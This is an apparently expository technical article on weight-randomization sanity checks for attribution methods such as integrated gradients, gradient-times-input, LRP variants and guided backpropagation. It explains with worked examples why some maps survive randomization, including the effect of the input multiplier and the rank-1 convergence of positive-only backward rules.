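Randomizing a model's weights preserves much of the pattern in the absolute values of integrated gradients and gradient-times-input attributions, but not their signs. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the signs. This probably explains why Sarpong and Commey disagreed with Mucsányi and colleagues about the 2018 results.

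Both results follow from the input multiplier. If a pixel has a positive value $x_i$ and the gradient there is $g_i$, its entry $e_i=x_ig_i$ in the gradient-times-input map splits into

$$\text{sign}(e_i)=\text{sign}(g_i), \qquad |e_i| = x_i\,|g_i| .$$

Randomizing the weights replaces $g_i$ with an unrelated number. The signs of the maps before and after randomization then agree only by chance, but their magnitudes still share the factor $x_i$. Integrated gradients with a black baseline is also a product of $x_i$ and $g_i$, where $g_i$ is the averaged gradient.

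The shared factor matters only where brightness varies. In an evenly gray image, the multiplier scales every entry equally and leaves the ranks alone. It matters most where pixels are exactly zero. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero and the rest are in unrelated orders, the earlier calculation for MNIST digits generalizes to

$$\rho_{\text{abs}} = \frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2},$$

which is 0 for $p=0$ and already 0.86 for $p=0.5$.

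Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect in a 2018 test with two random vectors. The image dominated whether they drew the vectors from a truncated normal or a uniform distribution. They concluded that methods of this kind could mostly reproduce the input when the gradients look like noise.

### Ten pixels by hand

The invented image below has six black pixels and four lit ones. The gradient from a trained network is unrelated to the gradient from a randomized network.

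| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained | 10 | −8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | −7 | −9 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, randomized | −5 | 1 | −7 | 3 | −8 | 4 | −10 | 9 | −6 | 2 |
| Gradient-times-input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 16 | −21 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input, randomized | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | −32 | 12 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

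Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation of the pixels' ranks, where tied pixels share their average rank. The mean rank of ten pixels is 5.5, so the calculation is easiest with each rank's difference from 5.5.

In the signed comparison, two lit pixels rank below the black ones and two rank above. The black pixels share ranks 3 to 8, so each gets a rank of 5.5, which is the mean of all ten ranks, and contributes nothing to the correlation. The lit pixels, 4 to 7, differ from that mean by 4.5, 3.5, −4.5 and −3.5 in the trained map and by 4.5, −4.5, 3.5 and −3.5 in the randomized one. The products of these differences add up to 20.25 − 15.75 − 15.75 + 12.25 = 1. The squared differences in each map add up to 65, so the signed correlation is 1/65, or about 0.02.

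In the absolute comparison, the six black pixels tie for ranks 1 to 6, so each gets rank 3.5, which is 2 below the mean. Together they contribute 6 × 4 = 24. The lit pixels are 4.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5 above the mean in the trained map and 3.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5 above it in the randomized one. The products of these distances add up to 15.75 + 11.25 + 8.75 + 2.25 = 38. The squared distances for each map again add up to 65, so the absolute correlation is (24 + 38)/65 = 62/65, or 0.95.

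| Comparison | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, all ten pixels | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Gradient-times-input, all ten pixels | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Gradient-times-input, four lit pixels only | 0.20 | 0.40 |

No randomized network could have had a much lower absolute score. Even if it ranked the four lit pixels in the opposite order from the trained network, the correlation would be 55/65, or 0.85. Leaving out the black pixels lowers the score to 0.40, but four pixels are too few to read much into that number.

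### The objection from two authors of integrated gradients

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this argument in *A Note About*, against the earlier short paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They had a stake in the outcome because they and Qiqi Yan had introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They limited the claim to integrated gradients on MNIST, and said explicitly that they were showing only that the short paper hadn't established that such methods are untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy.

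They blamed two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and including pixels that score zero in every network because they equal the baseline, such as the black background of an MNIST digit. In a simulation with pairs of random positive vectors, setting the same half of the entries to zero in both vectors raised the rank correlation above 0.8, consistent with the formula above.

They then repeated the cascading randomization on an MNIST network with three hidden layers, averaged over 50 images, and scored the integrated gradients maps in three ways. The absolute correlation over all pixels, the score used in the short paper, stayed high. The absolute correlation over nonzero pixels dropped sharply when the output layer was randomized and then levelled off around 0.4. The signed correlation over all pixels fell to 0.

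To test whether the plateau at 0.4 is a partial failure, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the images by pairs of random vectors and computed the same nonzero-pixel score. It averaged 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. So once the output layer is random, the trained and randomized maps are about as similar as two maps that share only the image. For a method with an input multiplier, this score is a better zero point than the pure noise maps that Adebayo and colleagues used for calibration. With a zero point of 0.42, a score of 0.4 is a pass, but a score of 0.6 would need an explanation.

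The change wasn't visible in the pictures because absolute heatmaps also drop the signs. Sundararajan and Taly instead drew positive and negative attributions in separate channels, always computing them for the original label. Parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative as the randomization proceeded. The trained network's map seemed to highlight whole strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed.

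Even these pictures didn't show the overall magnitude of the attributions, because the software stretched each map to fill the range from 0 to 255. A viewer who sees only the stretched map can't tell a confident prediction from a score near zero. Because of completeness, the sum of a map's entries tracks the class score. Sundararajan and Taly printed this sum under each picture, and it approached 0 as the randomization proceeded.

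The shrinking sum is less likely than the flipped signs to generalize to other randomizations. The short paper's random weights came from a distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small tend to produce small scores. With larger random weights, the sum could just as well grow.

### The reply

The short paper now includes a note that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses the concerns of Sundararajan and Taly. The longer paper reports the signed correlation and adds pictures that show positive and negative values in different colors. It also no longer lists integrated gradients among the methods that fail, and describes a difference between what people see and what the ranking measures.

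Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rescaling ignores properties such as completeness, but they maintain that these properties don't affect how people perceive the pictures. That is true of a rescaled heatmap, because rescaling removes the information. But software can still display it by printing the sum of the attributions beside the map, as Sundararajan and Taly did.

The photographs strengthen the reply. Few pixels in a photograph equal the baseline exactly, so tied zeros cannot explain why the outline of the junco stayed visible. The outline comes from ordinary variation in brightness and would remain even if the zero pixels were left out. The two groups therefore agree that the signs change, that the absolute pattern largely survives, and that people who look at absolute heatmaps can miss the difference. They still disagree about whether the method or the display is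 at fault.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) still scores its cascading test with the absolute rank correlation, on the grounds that sign conventions may differ between the original and the randomized attributions. This precaution is reasonable when comparing many methods, but it doesn't suit integrated gradients. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to both the magnitude and the sign of an attribution. A positive entry is a contribution toward the class score in any network, trained or random, so a flipped sign is a real change in the explanation.

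### Integrated gradients without the multiplier

If the input multiplier causes the resemblance, removing the multiplier should remove the resemblance. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by comparing ordinary integrated gradients with a version that keeps the averaged gradient but drops the factor $x-\bar{x}$. Following Ancona and colleagues, they call the ordinary version global and the version without the factor local.

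The image experiment randomized an Inception classifier from the top down with Xavier initialization, which scales the random weights to the size of each layer, and repeated the draw 10 times per layer. From the third step of the cascade onward, only the local maps looked random. The SSIM of the local maps was almost half that of the global maps. A repeat on ten images gave a similar pattern.

The rank correlation fell close to zero after the last layer was randomized and stayed there, with or without the multiplier. The split into sign and size predicts this if the comparison keeps the signs, because the multiplier cannot restore signs that the randomization has scrambled.

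Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested other methods in their local form, including DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures each unit against its value for a baseline input. Every method that does not change the gradient's backward rule responded to randomization, and so did DeepLIFT. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM have no input multiplier but still failed, so the multiplier cannot be the only cause of failure. On MNIST networks trained with shuffled labels, the global maps kept the shape of the digit, while the local maps showed almost none of it, with or without SmoothGrad.

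One of their measurements, infidelity, complicates the comparison for heavily randomized networks. For global integrated gradients, it measures the squared difference between the sum of the map and the change in the output, which are equal when completeness holds. Infidelity rose from about 2.8 for the trained network to 12.7 million partway through the cascade. The square root of 12.7 million is about 3,600, so the two quantities typically differed by thousands. At least one of them must have been large, whereas both were near zero in the MNIST experiment.

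Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the error to the integral, which software approximates by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points between the baseline and the input. This approximation is poor when the gradient changes abruptly between points. They found that replacing ReLUs and max-pooling with smooth versions greatly reduced the error, and they also suggest using more points. Without such a fix, part of the difference between a trained and a randomized map may be numerical error, which would make the method look more sensitive to the weights than it is.

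### What takes the place of the input in text

A text model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, which takes the place of pixel values. The gradient is taken with respect to those numbers and multiplied by the difference between the token's embedding and a baseline embedding. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros as the baseline.

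Nobody can interpret a single embedding dimension, so the software adds the entries up to get one score per token. If $e_{tk}$ is entry $k$ of the embedding of token $t$, $\bar{e}_{tk}$ the baseline and $G_{tk}$ the averaged gradient, the score is

$$a_t=\sum_k (e_{tk}-\bar{e}_{tk})\,G_{tk}.$$

The sum removes most of the input's structure. Suppose randomization turns the $G_{tk}$ into independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $a_t$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert e_t-\bar{e}_t\rVert$, so the token affects the typical size of its score only through the length of its difference vector. If the tokens in a sentence have difference vectors of similar length, even the absolute scores of two random networks are almost uncorrelated. On images, the absolute scores can remain correlated because pixel brightness can range from zero to the maximum within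 one image.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this on BERT, a transformer, which they fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. In examples such as "it is such a fantastic movie", they colored tokens green if they pointed toward positive sentiment and red if they pointed toward negative. After they randomized the classifier on top, the maps looked arbitrary with and without the multiplier. The median cosine similarity between original and randomized maps was close to zero for both versions, over 10 random draws per layer, and the Euclidean distance between the maps rose as soon as the top layer was random. Training on shuffled labels also visibly changed which words were highlighted.

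The median rank correlation was also near zero, but the correlation varied more than on images. Short sentences would be enough to cause this, because Spearman's coefficient for two unrelated rankings of $n$ items has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. The example has six words plus BERT's special starting token, so $n = 7$ and the standard deviation is 0.41. A single sentence can therefore easily give a high or low correlation by chance.

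Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that sanity-check results on images do not carry over to text. Their evidence supports this for visual inspection, because only a photograph leaves a visible outline in the attribution map. It gives weaker support for a general claim about the method, because the image and text experiments also differ in the network, the main similarity score and the summation over dimensions. SSIM, the main score for images, responds to local patterns. Cosine similarity, the main score for text, takes the signs of the attributions into account and would probably fall to zero on images too. They report rank correlation for both images and text, and by that score both versions of integrated gradients change in both settings.

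The same artifact can occur in text. If a tester pads short sentences with a filler token and uses that token's embedding as the baseline, every padded position scores exactly zero in every network. An absolute rank correlation that includes those positions would be high for the same reason as on MNIST.

### When the input belongs in the map

Multiplying by the input is correct for some purposes. Ancona and colleagues explain this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, shows that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying the gradient by those amounts shows that the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

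If randomization changes this model's coefficients to, say, 3 and −2, the contributions become $300,000 and −$2,000. The first investment still contributes more in absolute value, which is correct because a hundred times as much money went into it. Under an absolute rank correlation, the unchanged order would count against the method. But a contribution score *should* keep some of the input's structure when the model changes, and the signs and amounts show what the model did with the input.

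If a pixel never affects the output, its gradient is zero everywhere. The multiplier can't change that, so both methods give the pixel a score of zero, however bright it is. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property among the requirements for an attribution method.

The input's structure becomes a problem when the gradient is mostly noise, as Adebayo and colleagues suspected. Suppose 100 pixels of textured background each contribute +1 or −1 at random. In a heatmap of absolute values, the region's total is 100, while its signed total is typically around 10 in either direction. The heatmap makes the background look important even though its contributions nearly cancel. Summing signed scores over a region would reduce this effect, as summing over embedding dimensions does for text.

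A poorly chosen baseline causes a different error. Suppose a model responds to darkness, with $S(x)=1-x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For a black pixel, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives $(0-0)\times(-1)=0$, although the pixel's darkness entirely explains the high score. With a white baseline, it gives $(0-1)\times(-1)=1$. A black baseline works for MNIST, where black means no ink, but in a photograph of a black beetle on a white wall, it gives the beetle's black pixels zero attribution.

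Gradient-times-input has the further drawback that its baseline depends on how the software stores the image. Suppose a program recodes pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, by $x'=2x-1$, and adjusts the model so that its outputs stay the same. The gradient halves, and the product becomes

$$x'g' = (2x-1)\,\frac{g}{2} = \left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)g .$$

Mid-gray pixels, rather than black ones, now score zero. Integrated gradients avoids this if the baseline is recoded along with the image, because the factor of 2 in $x'-\bar{x}'$ cancels the halved gradient. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* compares this to converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which should not change how much of the prediction is due to the temperature.

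Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing the map both with and without the multiplier to see how much structure the input contributes. This takes little compute and is worth doing, but a large difference between the two maps does not prove that the map with the multiplier is wrong. In the investment example, the two maps rank the inputs in opposite orders and both are correct.

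## Guided backpropagation and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, yet it failed the 2018 weight tests more badly than the methods that do, so the cause must be its backward rule. Most variants of LRP also replace the backward rule, and Sixt and colleagues found in 2020 that nearly all of them fail too, because their maps hardly change when the last layers of VGG-16 or ResNet-50 are randomized. For the LRP rules that pass back only positive relevance, they proved that this failure must happen in a deep enough network under fairly mild conditions, but guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation.

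### Three measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny color photographs in ten classes). Each result comes from 200 validation images.

The random-logit test uses SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The two maps explain different scores, so they should differ. The test does not randomize the network, so it doesn't require knowing what a faithful map of a random network would look like.

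The cascading test follows the 2018 procedure, except that Sixt and colleagues also computed the SSIM with the inverted map and kept the higher value, because randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of an entire map. This is reasonable here because flipping the whole map adds only one bit of information. A changed sign is a real change for integrated gradients, though, since the map contains new information about each pixel when the signs of individual pixels change independently.

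The methods fell into the same two groups in both tests. SSIM was very close to 1 for guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor decomposition and the common LRP variants, even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. It was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. The grouping was the same on ResNet-50. There is no agreed SSIM threshold, but this hardly matters because the gap between the two groups is so wide.

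The third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, tests the backward rule. It replaces the relevance at an upper layer with each of two random vectors in turn and runs the backward pass from there. The cosine similarity of the two results is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Two random starting vectors have a cosine near 0, so any similarity further down comes from the backward rule. Using five random vectors per image gave 1,000 such paths.

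Every modified rule except basic LRP and DeepLIFT converged to a cosine of at least 0.99, an angle of at most about 8 degrees, although one unusual LRP setting converged less strongly on VGG-16. Convergence did not require a deep network, since the median cosine for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree, on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

In one example, Sixt and colleagues computed z-plus maps on VGG-16 for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same image. They report a difference of 0.000371 between the maps after rescaling both to 0 to 1. They suggest that people rarely noticed the problem because pictures in the standard datasets each show one kind of object, so a map that highlights that object looks right for any class.

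### Why positive-only rules lose the upper layers

Under the z-plus rule, unit $j$ hands its relevance down in proportion to the positive contributions it received. Collect these shares in a matrix $Z$ for each layer, with the shares of unit $j$ in column $j$. Every entry is non-negative and every column adds up to 1, whatever the weights are. The map is then

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r,$$

where $Z_1$ belongs to the layer next to the input and $r$ is the relevance at the output.

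Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices tends toward a matrix of rank 1 as the number of factors grows. Such a matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^{T}$, so multiplying it by any vector $r$ gives

$$c\,\gamma^{T} r = (\gamma^{T} r)\,c .$$

The bracket is a single number, so the upper layers can change only the map's magnitude and perhaps its sign, and the pattern is always $c$. Rescaling the map for display then removes any difference in magnitude.

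The proof has a geometric interpretation. The columns of $Z_1$ are vectors with no negative coordinates, and they enclose a cone. Each column of $Z_1Z_2$ is a weighted sum of those vectors with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. The new columns enclose a narrower cone, and each further layer narrows it again until only one direction is left.

An invented layer with two units shows how fast this can go. Suppose every layer has the same matrix:

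$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.61&0.52\\0.39&0.48\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^n\to\begin{pmatrix}4/7&4/7\\3/7&3/7\end{pmatrix}.$$

If each column represents a class, the columns are the two maps a user would see. Their corresponding entries differ by 0.3 after one layer, 0.09 after two and $0.3^n$ after $n$. The difference is about 0.002 after five layers and about $5\times10^{-8}$ after 14, which is roughly the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

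The same matrix shows why a cascade from the top changes the map so little. If a sixth layer with any non-negative shares sits on top of five such layers, the first entry of the map for a class score of 1 still lies between 0.5700 and 0.5725. But if the random layer is at the bottom, with rows $(0.1, 0.8)$ and $(0.9, 0.2)$, the map becomes about $(0.4, 0.6)$ and the order of the inputs reverses. The lower layers determine the pattern, and the cascade randomizes them last. The example also explains the flipped signs, because a random last layer that gives the class a negative score makes the whole map a negative multiple of $(4/7, 3/7)$.

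The theorem excludes chains whose matrices approach one with a zero column or two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no nonzero entry in common, meaning the two units use separate inputs. This matters for convolutions because a 1 by 1 filter never mixes neighboring positions, so convergence happens separately at each position in the image. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters spread the convergence across the image, but more slowly than a dense layer does.

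A limit theorem doesn't establish that 16 layers are enough for convergence, so Sixt and colleagues tested its speed by multiplying random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating each convolution as if it covered one position. The chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially and reached a single direction, up to floating-point precision, after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

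Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer a different explanation for LRP's low sensitivity. They bound the size of the attributions and show that for the alpha-beta rule the bound doesn't depend on the size of the weights. For example, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the gradient but doesn't change the shares of relevance that LRP passes back. For the z-plus rule, the entries of a map add up to at most 1 if the backward pass starts from 1.

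This bound is useful for the paper's main purpose, working out how many maps one must average for a stable result. It seems incomplete as an explanation of the randomization tests, because those tests usually rescale the maps, so their size doesn't affect the results. A layer that only swaps two units satisfies the same bound but changes the pattern completely. The narrowing cone explains why the pattern stays the same.

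### How each LRP rule fares

Basic LRP does not converge. On a ReLU network it equals gradient-times-input, so it belongs with the gradient methods, and the input multiplier affects both in the same way. Its shares of relevance can be negative, or larger than 1 when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. This makes the maps noisy but lets the upper layers affect them.

The z-plus rule, PatternNet and an altered version of DeepLIFT converge fastest. PatternNet estimates from data which part of a layer's input is signal.

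The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ has negative entries too, so the theorem does not cover it. It still converged in the experiments. To see why a few negative entries aren't enough, let the positive shares be those of the matrix $A$ above and let the negative contributions split evenly between the two inputs. The backward matrix is

$$\alpha A-\beta\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

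and each layer multiplies the difference between the two columns by $0.3\alpha$. For $\alpha=2$ the factor is 0.6, so the difference still shrinks, only more slowly than with z-plus. For $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ it is 1.5, and the difference grows.

Sixt and colleagues included the (5, 4) setting because their simulations suggested that it might avoid convergence. On VGG-16 it converged less strongly than the usual settings, but on ResNet-50 the convergence was still considerable. Its maps were also noisier, which defeats the purpose of separating positive and negative contributions. This convergence may partly explain why *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* found z-plus more stable on a deep network.

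Deep Taylor decomposition fails along with z-plus, because it uses the same rule in every layer that follows a ReLU. It has special rules for the first layer, whose inputs may be negative, but by design these rules also assign only non-negative shares.

This failure is awkward because Deep Taylor was supposed to supply the theory behind LRP. The idea is to explain each unit by comparing its input with a nearby root point, usually one where the unit's output is zero. The relevance of an input is its weight times its distance from the root point. Take a unit with weights $(1,-3)$ and input $(4,1)$, so that its output is 1:

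| Root point | Input minus root point | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, −3) |
| (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (4, 4/3) | (0, −1/3) | (0, 1) |

The first row is basic LRP and the second is z-plus. The third assigns all the relevance to the input with the negative weight. In each row, the root point makes the output zero and the relevances add up to 1, so these two conditions don't determine which row to choose.

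Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved a general version of this. If the root points stay fixed when the input moves slightly, the method takes a form similar to gradient-times-input. If the root points can move with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any attribution map. Sixt and Landgraf also found that the standard shortcut for choosing root points violates one of the theory's assumptions. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within the region around the input where the gradient is constant, but in a small multilayer perceptron many of the root points lay outside that region.

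In 2022, Arras and colleagues disputed the 2020 finding on Deep Taylor, claiming that the method's maps do not suffer from the reported problems. Sixt and Landgraf included a reproduction of that study in their paper and took it as an example of how hard it is to judge the quality of explanations by experiment. The algebraic result that the cone narrows as long as the shares are non-negative and overlap is more certain than either experiment.

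DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that clearly passed. It keeps two running totals, $r^{+}$ for positive relevance and $r^{-}$ for negative. For units whose value is higher than it was for the baseline input, a linear layer passes back

$$r^{+}_{\text{below}} = (W^{+})^{T} r^{+} + (W^{-})^{T} r^{-},$$

where $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ hold the positive and negative weights. The second term lets negative relevance that passes through a negative weight become positive, so the totals keep mixing. Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing by sending $r^{+}$ only through $W^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ only through $W^{-}$. This version converged, as their theory predicted. It is the best evidence in the paper that the lack of interaction between positive and negative relevance causes the failure, because almost everything else about the method stayed the same.

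Because z-plus maps barely depend on the class, some researchers proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. According to Sixt and colleagues, this does not solve the underlying problem. In the two-unit example, subtracting one class's map from the other's cancels the shared pattern and leaves $0.3^n(1,-1)$. Rescaling makes this tiny remainder visible, but it has the same shape for every pair of classes, apart from its sign.

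### The composite rule on two networks

Many users of LRP combine rules. The composite rule uses basic LRP in the dense layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of convolutional networks in geoscience, notes that the composite rule's proposers recommended it as best practice for deep convolutional networks. A further variant spreads relevance evenly over the inputs of the lowest layers. This adds another non-negative matrix, so it cannot restore information lost in the layers above.

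The composite partly works on VGG-16, which has three dense layers above a 7 by 7 grid of positions. Each position has its own connections to the first dense layer. Basic LRP does not converge in the dense layers, so the amount of relevance each position receives can depend on the class. Below the dense layers, the composite uses the alpha-beta rule, which holds the detail at each position fixed. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the network, the composite's maps changed mostly in how bright each region was, while the image structure within a region stayed the same.

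The cosine measurement is consistent with this. For convolutional layers it is computed position by position, so it shows that the pattern at a position has become fixed, but not whether that position has become brighter than its neighbors. A composite map on VGG-16 therefore contains some information about where the evidence for a class lies, roughly as Grad-CAM does, but its fine texture should not be read as evidence.

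On ResNet-50 the composite doesn't help. The network has only one dense layer, which is separated from the convolutions by global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole 7 by 7 grid. In the backward pass, pooling assigns the same vector to all 49 positions, so the class can still determine which features matter but not which positions do. The alpha-beta rule then starts on a grid so small that three stacked 3 by 3 filters span its full width. Relevance from all positions mixes almost at once, and the convergence is global.

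The two networks differ in other ways, including skip connections, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling step. An easy test would be to replace the dense layers in a VGG-style network with global average pooling. If the explanation is right, that network should lose most of the benefit of the composite rule.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

The theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, because the method removes negative signals but still multiplies by weights of both signs. Sixt and colleagues rely here on Nie and colleagues, whose 2018 experiments showed that guided backpropagation reproduces the input image when the network is random. The theory behind those experiments starts from a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one dense layer.

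Let a filter $w$ with random normal entries of standard deviation $c$ look at an image patch $y$. The filter is active if $w\cdot y>0$. Among the active filters, the components of $w$ at right angles to $y$ point every which way and average out, while the component along $y$ is always positive. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

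so adding up the active filters gives back a picture of the patch.

The backward pass weights each filter by a signal $V$ from the dense layer. For the plain gradient, $V$ is positive as often as negative, so its mean is zero, the image patch cancels out and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation sets the negative values of $V$ to zero, which makes the mean positive, so the patch remains. The result is about the same for every class because the positive weights of each class have about the same average. The recovery is only approximate, even with unlimited filters, because the formula scales every patch to the same length and a dim patch comes out as strong as a bright one.

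The averaging requires many more filters than there are pixels in a patch. For a 3 by 3 color patch with 27 values, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about 1,000 filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. A dense layer has to average over the whole image. On 64 by 64 pixel images, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still recovered the image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

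Nie and colleagues argue that the dense layers add almost nothing in a trained network, where the map shows only the patches that the filters let through. They base this on two units in VGG-16's first dense layer, whose weights had nearly identical histograms. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because two units can have the same distribution of weights and still connect to entirely different features.

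Their measurements support the conclusion better. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the guided backpropagation maps for two random classes were much closer to each other than the gradient maps were, on both the trained and the random VGG-16. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

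### Are the maps a record of the information used?

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain guided backpropagation and z-plus with one theory and judge the maps more favorably. They think these maps show the input information that the network used and should not be read as scores for each pixel.

Zheng and colleagues generalize the averaging argument. Guided backpropagation and LRP both remove terms from the backward pass in a way that makes the result more similar to the layer's activations, which they call negative filtering. They prove that the map approximates the input in a random network with one hidden layer, provided that the layer has enough units and the weights favor no direction. A second theorem shows that in deeper networks, if the signal arriving at a layer resembles that layer's activations,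 the signal leaving it will resemble the activations of the layer below better than an unrelated signal would. Random upper layers preserve this resemblance from layer to layer, so randomizing them changes the map little.

The fit is looser for z-plus than for guided backpropagation. Z-plus also divides by each unit's total positive contribution. Zheng and colleagues drop this divisor because they rescale the finished map, but rescaling cancels only a factor that is the same across the whole map, and this one differs from unit to unit.

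Several experiments on VGG-16 support the theory. Cosine similarity between the map and the image rose as more layers, counting from the top, used a filtering rule, and it was higher for random weights than for trained ones. Zheng and colleagues also compared three kinds of random weights. Weights drawn uniformly from a ring, which favor no direction, gave about the same similarity as normally distributed weights. Weights drawn independently from the range −1 to 1, which favor the diagonals, gave much lower similarity and distorted the colors. The theory of Nie and colleagues assumes normal weights, so it does not predict the result for the ring.

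To challenge the rank-1 theory of Sixt and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them. In a linear layer, for instance, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps do depend on the upper layers, contrary to the theory's prediction that the maps survive every change to those layers.

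But that doesn't follow from the theorem. Deleting nearly all connections creates some units that share no inputs and others that have no connections at all, and Sixt and colleagues exclude both cases. Each unit in the first dense layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs, so keeping 0.25% of them leaves about 63, spread over 49 positions and 512 features. Almost any backward method would lose content with so few connections.

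Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues does agree with Sixt and colleagues. They started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers but were the same when it started from high layers. For z-plus, a chain of matrices that tends to rank 1 would produce this result.

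The two theories are therefore compatible on most of the evidence and differ mainly over the word "used". Zheng and colleagues are right that a trained network's map contains information about the network. In their pictures, the trained network's map loses the leaves and branches behind a bird because the background does not activate the upper units, while a random network's map keeps them. Starting the backward pass from successive layers can show where such details get lost. In one photograph of a magnifying glass, misclassified as "tub", drain features became more prominent from layer to layer.

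They also fed maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified images correctly more often when their maps were enough to preserve its decision.

None of this shows that the map identifies what decided between two classes. The maps for the Persian cat and the spaniel were practically the same, although the two scores must depend on different evidence. A random dense layer makes a different decision from the same features, but the map does not change. These maps seem to show which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers. They can help determine whether the network registered an object at all, but they don't show why it chose one label over another.

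### A test of SplitLRP in 2026

A newer variant of LRP allows a check of the rank-1 explanation on a method that Sixt and colleagues had not seen. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks that have only non-negative weights. The step that makes this possible is the identity

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b .$$

The rewritten network produces the same output, and SplitLRP then applies the epsilon rule to it. The epsilon rule is nearly basic LRP, which does not converge on an ordinary network. But when weights and activations are non-negative, all of the rule's shares are non-negative too, so it should behave like z-plus.

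Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after, averaging over their 566 test images. The histogram score and the rank correlation do not depend on the overall magnitude of a map's values.

| Method | Histogram score | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| SplitLRP, layer 19 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.562 |
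| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.446 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

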